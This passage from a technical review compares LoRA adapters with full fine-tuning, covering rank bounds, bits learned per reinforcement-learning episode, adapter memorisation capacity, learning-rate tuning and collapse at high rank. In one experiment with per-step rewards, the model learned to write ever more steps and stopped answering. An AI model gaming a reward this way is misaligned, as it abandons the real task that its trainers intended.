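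Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. In two of their tasks, MRPC and QQP, the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC uses pairs of sentences and has about 3,700 training examples, while QQP uses pairs of questions and has about 363,000.

| Model | Trained numbers needed for MRPC | Trained numbers needed for QQP |
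|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Larger models generally needed fewer trainable parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and found that the number needed for the tasks they tested fell steadily as pretraining went on. This was early evidence that pretraining makes small interventions sufficient, and Hu and colleagues drew on it when they proposed LoRA.

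The 90% rule sets a threshold relative to full fine-tuning's accuracy, so a model can meet it while recovering less than 90% of the gain over guessing. On a balanced yes-or-no task where full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, a model at the threshold scores 81%. Guessing scores 50%, so the model recovers 31 of the 40 points gained, or 78%. The unstable results at the 100% threshold suggest that the last few points may take many more trained parameters than the first 31.

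These results also don't show that a low-rank update is enough. Each column of $P$ is a random direction through all the weights, so training even one number typically changes every matrix at full rank. The RoBERTa-Large update is "low-dimensional" in the first of the four senses because it has only 207 trained parameters, but this doesn't show that it is low-dimensional in the second sense, matrix rank.

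*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formally defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability 1. If the set is flat, this is the number of independent conditions, as in the toy example. Otherwise it depends on the whole shape of the set. For instance, if all solutions lie within a bounded region, the intrinsic dimension is the full $D$, because a random plane of any lower dimension has some chance of missing the region. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest looser definitions that allow a small probability of failure or accept near-solutions, and they note that the 90% rule already accepts near-solutions.

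The measured values are only upper limits. A run that reaches the threshold with 207 numbers proves that 207 are enough, but 150 might also be enough even if a run with 150 fails, because the optimiser may have missed a solution. Subspaces chosen to suit the task might need even fewer numbers.

### What a finite dataset can demand

The subspace method requires many training runs. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, instead derive a bound from the size of the dataset. They consider $N$ training examples and a network with $K$ outputs, and assume that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change linearly:

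$$f_{W_0+\Delta}(x) \approx f_{W_0}(x) + \langle \nabla f_{W_0}(x), \Delta\rangle.$$

Under this assumption, the update $\Delta$ affects the training predictions only through $KN$ numbers. If the training problem has a best solution at all, Jang and colleagues prove that it has one whose rank $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le KN.$$

The proof starts with a best solution and reduces its rank. When the problem is rewritten in terms of symmetric matrices, a rank-$r$ solution can be adjusted in $r(r+1)/2$ independent ways without using any new directions. If this number exceeds $KN$, at least one adjustment leaves every training prediction unchanged. Moving far enough along it removes a direction from the solution, which lowers the rank without raising the loss. This step can be repeated until $r(r+1)/2 \le KN$.

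A second theorem shows that if LoRA's rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2 > KN$, then after an arbitrarily small random change to the loss, every local minimum is global. Training can still be slow, but gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

For a classifier with two output scores and 32 training examples, $KN = 64$. At rank 10, $r(r+1)/2$ is 55, and at rank 11 it is 66, so a best solution of rank 10 or less exists, and LoRA has no bad local minima at rank 11 or above. The bound on the best solution's rank grows with the square root of the number of examples. With 3,200 examples, it rises from 10 to 112.

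For models that generate text, the bound soon becomes useless. $K$ is then the size of the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3, and each token of a demonstration counts as an example. The bound is already 505 for one token, and after 66 tokens it exceeds 4,096, the highest rank possible for any weight matrix in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If the unembedding stays frozen, it computes all 128,000 scores from a vector of 4,096 numbers. The proof depends only on the number of independent outputs, so 4,096 can replace $K$. The bound then reaches 4,096 after 2,049 tokens, which is still only a handful of long answers.

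Nguyen-Chi and colleagues obtain the same kind of bound without assuming linear outputs. Let the columns of $H$ be all the vectors that enter a weight matrix during training, and let the layers before it stay frozen. An update $T$ to that matrix can affect the loss only through the product $TH$, so two updates that agree on these vectors are interchangeable. When training penalises large updates in a way that corresponds to LoRA with weight decay, one of the best solutions has low rank. They extend the result to several adapted layers. For the query matrix of an attention head, the rank is at most

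$$\min\Big\{d_k,\ \operatorname{rank}(H_Q),\ \operatorname{rank}(H_K),\ \sum_i (n_i-1)\Big\}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the width of the head, $H_Q$ and $H_K$ hold the vectors entering its query and key matrices, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in training example $i$. The last term subtracts 1 per example because adding a constant to all scores does not change the softmax output.

This bound also becomes trivial after only a few prompts. A head in Qwen2.5-1.5B has width 128. With prompts of 20 tokens, the last term grows by 19 per prompt and passes 128 at the seventh. Unless the vectors in $H_Q$ or $H_K$ span few directions, the theorem's bound is then no tighter than 128, the maximum rank of any matrix with 128 rows.

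Nguyen-Chi and colleagues tested their threshold on three classification tasks by adapting a query block in a single head of layers 7 and 8 of that model. Adapters below the estimated rank ended with a clearly higher training loss. Those at or above it followed nearly the same loss curve and came close to full fine-tuning. This is consistent with reports that rank 1 is enough when every matrix has an adapter, because the correction can then be spread across many adapters instead of being confined to a single head.

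Without the linear assumption, training is no longer guaranteed to find a good adapter. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues construct a smooth loss for which LoRA has a bad local minimum at zero at any rank of 2 or more. Their rank bounds therefore guarantee only that a good adapter exists.

How many examples an adapter needs to do well on new inputs is a separate question. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* gives a lower bound on the error that grows with the adapter's permitted rank, even if the target has a lower rank. The bound cannot hold for every training method. Raising the rank limit cannot worsen the best achievable error, because an adapter of rank 8 also satisfies a limit of 64. Another theorem in the same paper also implies this.

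### One bit per episode

Jang and colleagues count every output as a separate constraint on the adapter, however little information it carries. Thinking Machines instead measures the information in bits, and finds that the amount differs greatly between imitation and reinforcement learning.

In SFT, every token of a demonstration carries information. Language models typically have a loss of around 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token answer contains about 1,000 bits of information that the model could not already predict. An adapter would need to store about that much to memorise the answer exactly, but should need less to learn the general skill behind it.

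GRPO and other policy-gradient methods learn from an answer $y$ through an update of the form

$$g = A\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction to change the weights to make the answer more likely, and we can compute it without knowing the reward. Only the advantage $A$, a single number, depends on whether the answer was correct. By the data processing inequality from information theory, the update $g$ cannot carry more information about the reward than $A$ does. If the reward is pass or fail, each episode (one sampled answer and its reward) provides about one bit.

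In Thinking Machines' experiment on MATH, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per answer, that makes about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has almost ten times as many trained parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. This provided about 5.3 million bits, as many as 5,300 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result.

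One bit per episode is a high estimate, because a pass-or-fail reward yields a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits, and a model that never succeeds gets no information. Rewards for different answers to the same problem also carry overlapping information. If a problem has one correct answer, 32 rewards can at most identify which of 32 different attempts is right, or show that none is. These 33 possible outcomes carry at most $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits, per problem, which would reduce the total for the MATH experiment from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

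The limit comes from using one reward for a whole answer. Thinking Machines note that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, summarises an analysis by Yingru Li in which giving each step its own advantage raises the limit to the total entropy of the rewards.

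### How many bits a trained number stores

Comparing the bits in a training signal with an adapter's parameter count requires an estimate of how many bits each parameter can store. Thinking Machines cite 2 bits per parameter, a figure from experiments that trained whole networks on synthetic facts. The capacity per parameter could be different for adapters, because they act only through a frozen model.

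Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured their capacity with random data. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, which makes 704 bits. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so if the trained model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504. Tan and colleagues added sequences until the total stopped rising. For a small model of 2.2 million weights, they found:

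| What they trained | Trained numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| 190 vectors placed before the input | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adapter parameter, and the amount stored was still rising when training stopped. If Llama-3.1-8B's rank-1 adapter also stores 2 bits per parameter, its 2.75 million parameters could hold 5.5 million bits. That is 17 times the 320,000 bits of training signal in the MATH experiment and slightly more than the 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. R1-Zero is much larger than Llama-3.1-8B, so its rank-1 adapter would hold more.

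The number of bits each weight is assumed to store matters just as much for estimates of how much information token-by-token training provides. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token. It checks this against the size of GPT-4, assuming a trillion weights of about 30 bits each and 10 trillion training tokens. But 30 bits is roughly the memory a weight occupies, and networks in experiments have stored only 2 to 4 bits per weight. With those figures, the same check gives 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token.

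An adapter's capacity depends on more than its parameter count. In the table, the 36,000 numbers placed before the input stored one sixteenth as much per number as a LoRA adapter of about the same size. The frozen model can also limit how much an adapter stores. On a model with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per number, because the model's output scores were so small that no token could reach a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter's weights. After Tan and colleagues added one more trained number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per number.

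### What the bit count leaves open

An adapter with ample capacity may still be unable to express what a model learns from the rewards. Someone with the base model, prompts, training code, random seeds and all 320,000 rewards can rerun the training and recover the fully fine-tuned weights exactly, provided the hardware gives repeatable results. So 320,000 bits are enough to describe the update, but decoding them takes a full training run. We can't determine from this count whether some rank-1 adapter would work as well as the fully fine-tuned weights, because that depends on the adapter's expressivity.

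The count also doesn't show how much of the available information the adapter learns. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, once with SFT and once with GRPO. They planted secrets among ordinary questions. The model could learn these secrets, such as a user's random two-digit code (6.6 bits), only from the training signal. SFT stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit codes, while GRPO stored none of either.

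The model never guessed an eight-digit code correctly, so it never received a reward for one. For each two-digit code planted 64 times, the model made 1,536 guesses, of which between 0 and 10 were correct. A single correct guess reveals the entire code, because the reward confirms it. Yet for the code that the model guessed correctly ten times, training reduced the number of bits needed to encode it by only 0.48, so the updates transferred very little of the reward's information to the adapter.

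The model could already solve 77% of three-digit additions before training, and both SFT and GRPO raised this to about 94%. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. GRPO could store this information on this task because the model often wrote the correct answer itself, and an update that makes a rewarded answer more likely contains the whole answer. The one-bit limit applies to the information the reward adds, so an update can carry more than one bit in total.

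*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a 2026 essay, argues against measuring learning speed in bits. It points out that reinforcement learning can improve a model markedly within tens of steps, although each answer provides few bits. SFT on the model's own correct answers gives a signal for every token but, according to the essay, works less well. The proposed explanation is that every bit of reward concerns success at the task, whereas most bits in a demonstration concern wording and other details. The essay is explicitly speculative and reports no measurements. It accepts that the bits are scarce, and concludes that reinforcement learning succeeds only where the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. If so, small adapters may do well in reinforcement learning partly because reinforcement learning fails on tasks that would need a large change.

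A denser reward should make the limit on information less important. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Gernitis tested whether a denser reward also requires a higher rank. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO and three kinds of reward: one for each answer, one for each reasoning step, and one from a larger model for each token. The scores are averages over three runs on 100 test problems.

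| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Per reasoning step (highest score during training) | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Per token | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 kept up with full fine-tuning in all three cases. With per-step rewards, accuracy later collapsed to about zero at every rank and in full fine-tuning because the model learned to write more and more steps and stopped giving an answer.

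Gernitis concludes that the capacity argument is wrong and that optimisation, not information, determines how large an adapter must be, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The bit count is an upper limit on how much a model can learn from a signal, so a richer signal allows more learning but does not require it. Per-token rewards raised accuracy only about 5 points above the base model's 37.5%, which left little room for a larger adapter to show an advantage. The runs were also short. The model produced 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens each and therefore received no more than 2.5 million per-token rewards. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.1 million parameters, which can hold about 2 million bits, so even the densest reward may not have exceeded its capacity.

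## LoRA against full fine-tuning in experiments

*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on the same data. LoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as its adapters covered the MLP matrices and had enough capacity for the data. Other researchers have found cases where full fine-tuning does better, and one pair found that LoRA can fail completely at high rank. In some of these cases, a good adapter probably existed but training didn't find it.

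### Supervised fine-tuning at different ranks

For SFT, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through Tulu3, a broad instruction dataset, or part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning examples. It measured loss instead of scoring sampled answers because loss is less noisy. It repeated each run at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Each published curve shows the lowest loss that any learning rate achieved at each step.

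Full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA followed nearly the same curve, with the loss falling by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. Lower ranks followed this curve at first, then kept improving more slowly, and the lowest ranks fell behind earliest. This fits the bit count, since an adapter with fewer trained parameters should reach its capacity sooner. On the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, however, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, possibly by chance.

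Where the adapters were placed mattered as well as their size. Many LoRA papers adapted only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had recommended. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices (0.25 billion trainable parameters) with rank-128 adapters on the MLP matrices (0.24 billion). The MLP adapters did clearly better, and adding attention adapters to them did not improve results further. The company saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning and in a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many MLPs.

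Thinking Machines' tentative explanation is that in a short fine-tuning run, training on one token changes the prediction for another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. The dot product sums over all weights, so the matrices with the most weights dominate it. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP matrices hold about 81% of the weights. On this account, adapters that leave them out can't reproduce the early steps of full fine-tuning.

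On a subset of 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, LoRA's gap to full fine-tuning was small at a batch size of 32 and shrank during training, but it persisted at larger batch sizes. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so a developer who can choose the batch size may lose little by using LoRA.

These comparisons count training steps rather than compute. Thinking Machines calculates that a LoRA step takes slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of a full fine-tuning step, because it skips the gradient for the frozen weight matrix.

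### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

In Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs, and did well over a wider range of learning rates. The company trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH, again sweeping the learning rate. It avoided Qwen models here because their pretraining included data that improves their math performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

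A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 harder problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With the best learning rate for each setting, LoRA at every rank tested and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace. They also did similarly well on problems outside the training set from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both methods lengthened the model's reasoning and led it to backtrack and check its own work. These similarities are better evidence that the methods have similar effects than one equal score would be, but the company did not compare the output distributions.

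Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so independent replications carry extra weight:

- In a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics for 500 steps. The training reward of a rank-1 adapter followed that of full fine-tuning.
- mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small datasets with Qwen3-4B, in both SFT and reinforcement learning.
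- Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for customers, tested SFT on writing clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up.
- Gernitis, whose rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on MATH, tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

All four support the claim for small or short runs. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result, but none of the four comes close to that scale.

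### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

In the Thinking Machines experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to sweeps over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8.

Part of the reason is that the same learning rate moves the model less under LoRA. The usual optimiser, Adam, changes each trained number by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. Full fine-tuning therefore moves each weight by about $\eta$. In LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so at the first step only the change in $B$ has any effect. If $a_j$ is entry $j$ of $A$ at rank 1, that step moves a weight in column $j$ by

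$$\alpha\,\eta\,|a_j|.$$

Thinking Machines used $\alpha = 32$. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the entries of $A$ start between −1/64 and 1/64, so no weight moves by more than $\eta/2$, and the average move is $\eta/4$.

This explains the direction of the difference but not its size. Thinking Machines tried to derive the factor and got the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and doubles when the width doubles. The measured factor, however, stays near 10 at every width. The company says it has no adequate theory.

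The best learning rate depends little on LoRA's rank. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 pieces, each with the same expected first update. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so the expected first change to the weights is the same at every rank. In the sweeps, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of 2 between ranks 4 and 512, although it was lower at rank 1. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) also derives that the best learning rate doesn't depend on rank with this scaling, and finds that it falls as $1/\sqrt{r}$ without the division by $r$. However, the paper also finds that dividing by $r$ leaves a narrower range of stable learning rates.

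The best learning rate for LoRA also depends on the length of the run. While $B$ is still close to zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect, so LoRA learns slowly at first and speeds up as $B$ grows. For runs of under about 100 steps, Thinking Machines suggests, on preliminary evidence, a learning rate about 15 times that of full fine-tuning, instead of 10 times.

### How an untuned learning rate creates a false gap

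A simple example shows how much using a single learning rate can distort a comparison. Suppose two methods can reach the same minimum, and near it the loss is $\lambda\theta^2/2$, where $\theta$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. Let $\lambda$ be 1 for method P and 10 for method Q.

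| Learning rate | Method P after one step | Method Q after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% of the distance remains | reaches the minimum |
| 1 | reaches the minimum | nine times as far away, and diverging |

A paper that tried only a rate of 0.1 would conclude that Q is better, and one that tried only 1 would conclude that Q doesn't work at all.

Untuned learning rates have probably distorted many comparisons in research on LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants on four models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights. Once they had tuned the learning rates, the peak scores of all ten methods were within 1 to 2% of one another. For Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics,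 the best and worst methods differed by 0.84 percentage points.

PiSSA, one of the variants, starts its adapter from the largest singular components of the frozen matrix and did best at about a tenth of ordinary LoRA's learning rate. Lee and colleagues measured a much higher maximum curvature for PiSSA at the start of training, as the toy example would predict. The PiSSA paper had reported an accuracy gain of around 10% over LoRA on GSM8K.

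If LoRA and full fine-tuning are compared at a single learning rate, and their best rates differ by a factor of ten, at least one of them is badly tuned. A rate chosen for full fine-tuning will make LoRA look too weak, and full fine-tuning may become unstable at a rate chosen for LoRA.

### Code and mathematics in 2024

The best-known result against LoRA comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman, Portes and colleagues swept the learning rate for each method, so untuned learning rates do not explain the result. They applied LoRA to every matrix in the transformer's layers and trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, either by continuing pretraining on raw text or by SFT. The scores below are the best for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank they tried.

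| Training | Tokens in the training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 20 billion | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | 14.7 billion | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| SFT, code | 73 million | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| SFT, mathematics | 103 million | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning widened with more data. On code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. Thinking Machines accepts this result and attributes it to LoRA's limited capacity. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, rank-256 adapters have 0.70 billion trained parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, they can store 1.4 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens at about 1 bit per token contain 20 billion bits.

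In SFT, rank 256 closed the gap with full fine-tuning, but the lower ranks that most developers used did not. After four passes through the code data, rank 16 scored 35.8%, about 14 points below full fine-tuning's best score, and rank 64 scored 41.7%. Limited capacity explains this gap less well. Rank-16 adapters for a model of this size have about 44 million parameters and can hold about 88 million bits, which should be enough even to memorise the 73 million tokens. Adapters may learn slowly well before they reach capacity. On Tülu-v2-mix, a broader instruction dataset, low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, GSM8K and general knowledge.

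Biderman and colleagues had already found much of what made LoRA work in later experiments. Its best learning rate is about ten times higher than that of full fine-tuning, adapters on the MLP matrices provide most of the benefit, and adapters on attention alone are not enough. Thinking Machines tested a denser range of ranks, related dataset size to the point where each rank falls behind, and found that the gap disappeared in reinforcement learning. The 2024 paper's claim that LoRA learns less therefore still holds for continued pretraining and for code at ordinary ranks, but is too broad for post-training as a whole. Its other claim, that LoRA forgets less, held up when Shuttleworth and colleagues compared models that had learned the new task equally well.

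The two groups disagree about LoRA's scale factor $\alpha$. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues found that $\alpha = 512$ beat $\alpha = 32$ at every learning rate they tried, while Thinking Machines used 32 at every rank and could not improve on it. Raising $\alpha$ by a factor of 16 and lowering the learning rate by the same factor leaves the first update unchanged but makes $A$ change 16 times more slowly relative to its starting size. So $\alpha$ can affect training even when the learning rate is adjusted to compensate, though neither group tested whether this explains their disagreement.

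### Adapter types in reinforcement learning

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached a less favourable conclusion about LoRA. They took a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained it for 1,024 steps on about 17,400 mathematics problems. They averaged the scores over six benchmarks.

| Method | Average score | Recovered gain |
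|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% | 77% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% | 45% |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6% | 139% |
| PiSSA, rank 32 | 0.2% | below zero |

Yin and colleagues' experiments do not firmly support their conclusions that reinforcement learning needs a minimum level of expressivity, which rank 1 does not reach, and that developers should replace LoRA with methods such as DoRA. Full fine-tuning gained only 4.4 points, so small differences in score become large differences in the share of that gain an adapter recovers, and three of the six benchmarks have just 30 problems each. Limited expressivity cannot explain why rank 16 beat rank 32, because a rank-32 adapter can represent every rank-16 update. DoRA's lead over LoRA also shrank from 4.1 points to 0.2 on the 7-billion-weight version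 of the model.

The main runs also used the same learning rate, $10^{-5}$, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues tested lower rates for LoRA but none higher. Since the best rates for the two methods usually differ by about a factor of ten, $10^{-5}$ may have been too low for LoRA or too high for full fine-tuning.

PiSSA's collapse is a training failure. PiSSA begins as an exact copy of the starting model, so at least one setting of its parameters scores 40.5%, but training lowered its score to 0.2%. The same is true of IA³, which only rescales activations and fell to 22.3%. Yin and colleagues attribute PiSSA's failure to a conflict between its starting directions and the directions in which reinforcement learning changes the weights. The learning rate is a simpler possible explanation, because PiSSA needed a rate about ten times lower than LoRA's in Lee and colleagues' SFT experiments,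 but nobody has yet tested this on Yin and colleagues' setup.

The rank-1 adapter raised the starting model's score by 3.5 points on HMMT and lowered it by 6.7 on AIME 2024, both competition benchmarks. This conflicts with the successful rank-1 runs of Thinking Machines, Hugging Face and Gernitis, but Yin and colleagues' model had less left to gain because it had already had extensive reasoning training.

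### Collapse at high rank

Kazakov and Javat (2026) report a sharper failure in *Structure Over Scale*. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems, varying only the LoRA rank.

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning reached 77.3% with the same random seed, so the low-rank results agree with those from Thinking Machines, but the high-rank results do not. A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, including the one that scored 79.3%. Limited expressivity therefore cannot explain the high-rank results, and training must have failed to find a solution that the adapter could represent.

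#### DoRA and QuanTA

Kazakov and Javat compared LoRA with two adapters that restrict the update in other ways. DoRA separates the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction:

$$W' = m\cdot\frac{W+BA}{\|W+BA\|_c},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_c$ is the length of each column and $m$ holds one trained length per column. Take a column (3, 4), which has length 5. If the LoRA part changes it to (6, 8), DoRA scales it back to length 5 unless training has also changed $m$. A runaway $BA$ can therefore turn the columns but not make them longer. Rescaling the columns by different amounts also changes the matrix in many directions, so DoRA's total update can have full rank even when $BA$ has rank 1.

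QuanTA builds a large update from small tensors (arrays with several indices), a technique from quantum physics. It describes each of 4,096 positions by three coordinates from 1 to 16, because $16^3 = 4{,}096$. In its simplest form, the update is a Kronecker product of three 16 × 16 matrices, so each entry of the large matrix is the product of one entry from each small matrix. This takes 768 trained numbers, compared with 8,192 for rank-1 LoRA. The rank of the large matrix is the product of the three small ranks, so it can be as high as 4,096. Kazakov and Javat tested a more elaborate version with 35.3 million trained numbers for the whole model, fewer than LoRA at rank 16.

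With the first random seed, DoRA at rank 16 and QuanTA both scored 84.0%. Over three seeds they averaged 74.4% and 75.1%, against 73.2% for full fine-tuning, but each method's scores varied by at least 13 points between seeds. An earlier abstract of *Structure Over Scale* claimed that such adapters consistently outperform full fine-tuning and LoRA. The data better support the later version, which claims only that they are competitive with full fine-tuning.

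QuanTA's success suggests that high rank is not harmful in itself, since its updates were spread over many more directions than LoRA's. The evidence for DoRA's stability is more limited. Kazakov and Javat tested it only up to rank 64, where it scored 75.0% and LoRA still scored 73.1%, so these experiments don't show whether DoRA would remain stable at rank 128. QuanTA can also collapse. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained on MATH, one of three QuanTA runs ended at 0.8%, while LoRA at rank 16 stayed between 27% and 34%.

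#### Larger batches and fewer updates

Small batches may have made the updates too noisy. The standard batch held 64 answers, eight for each of eight problems. Kazakov and Javat tried larger batches but kept to a single pass through the data, so larger batches also meant fewer updates.

| Method | 64 answers, 674 updates | 128 answers, 337 updates | 256 answers, 168 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
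| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

Rank 256 still collapsed with larger batches, and rank 64 collapsed too. A second seed gave nearly the same results for rank 64. In the runs with 168 updates, rank 8 was still improving when training ended, while ranks 64 and above never started to learn. The table does not separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of updates, and the learning rate was the same in every column. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of eight raised rank 256's score only to 6.6%.

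#### Comparison with the Thinking Machines protocol

Thinking Machines used the same base model and, according to Kazakov and Javat, saw no collapse at rank 128.

| | Thinking Machines | Kazakov and Javat |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | DeepMath | the 5,399 hardest in DeepMath |
| Learning rate | swept for each condition | $10^{-5}$ at every rank |
| Schedule | constant | 10% warm-up, then cosine decay to 15% of the peak |
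| Batch | large, by Kazakov and Javat's description | 64 answers |
| Reward | correct answer | correct answer, plus up to 0.75 for format |
| Scale factor $\alpha$ | 32 | 32 |

The most important difference is that the learning rate was not tuned. Using the same rate for all ranks is a reasonable starting point when LoRA divides its update by $r$, but the argument for doing so covers only the first steps of training. Thinking Machines found that the learning curves for different ranks separate later in training.

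A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ also appears to have been close to the limit of stability in this setup. Kazakov and Javat report that every method collapsed when the learning rate was constant. In the run they show, QuanTA's reward peaked near step 200 and fell to almost zero by step 280. They used a decaying rate for all further experiments, and they acknowledge that tuning the rate for each rank could shift the point of collapse. The obvious next experiment is a learning-rate sweep at rank 128.

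Using the same learning rate at every rank does not always cause collapse. Gernitis used $3\times10^{-5}$, three times Kazakov and Javat's rate, and rank 256 did as well as rank 1. Compared with Kazakov and Javat's experiment, Gernitis's used a smaller model and easier problems, and it ran for only 100 steps. Gernitis also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, while Kazakov and Javat did not.

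A developer therefore cannot assume that a higher rank is always safer, even when memory allows it. But the results do not establish a maximum rank for reinforcement learning, and they provide little evidence about whether small adapters are expressive enough. Rank 1 was among the best LoRA settings in the sweep.

Kazakov and Javat examined whether the effective rank of the trained updates, which estimates how many directions carry most of the change, could explain why some adapters failed. The working rank-64 adapter had an effective rank of 13.8, while the failed rank-128 and rank-256 adapters had 9.7 and 18.0. The failures fall on both sides of the working adapter, so no single threshold on effective rank separates success from failure.

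### Theory of LoRA training

Theorists have asked when LoRA training can get stuck. In the two toy problems Rushka and Klabjan studied, it does not get stuck if it starts from a suitable point.

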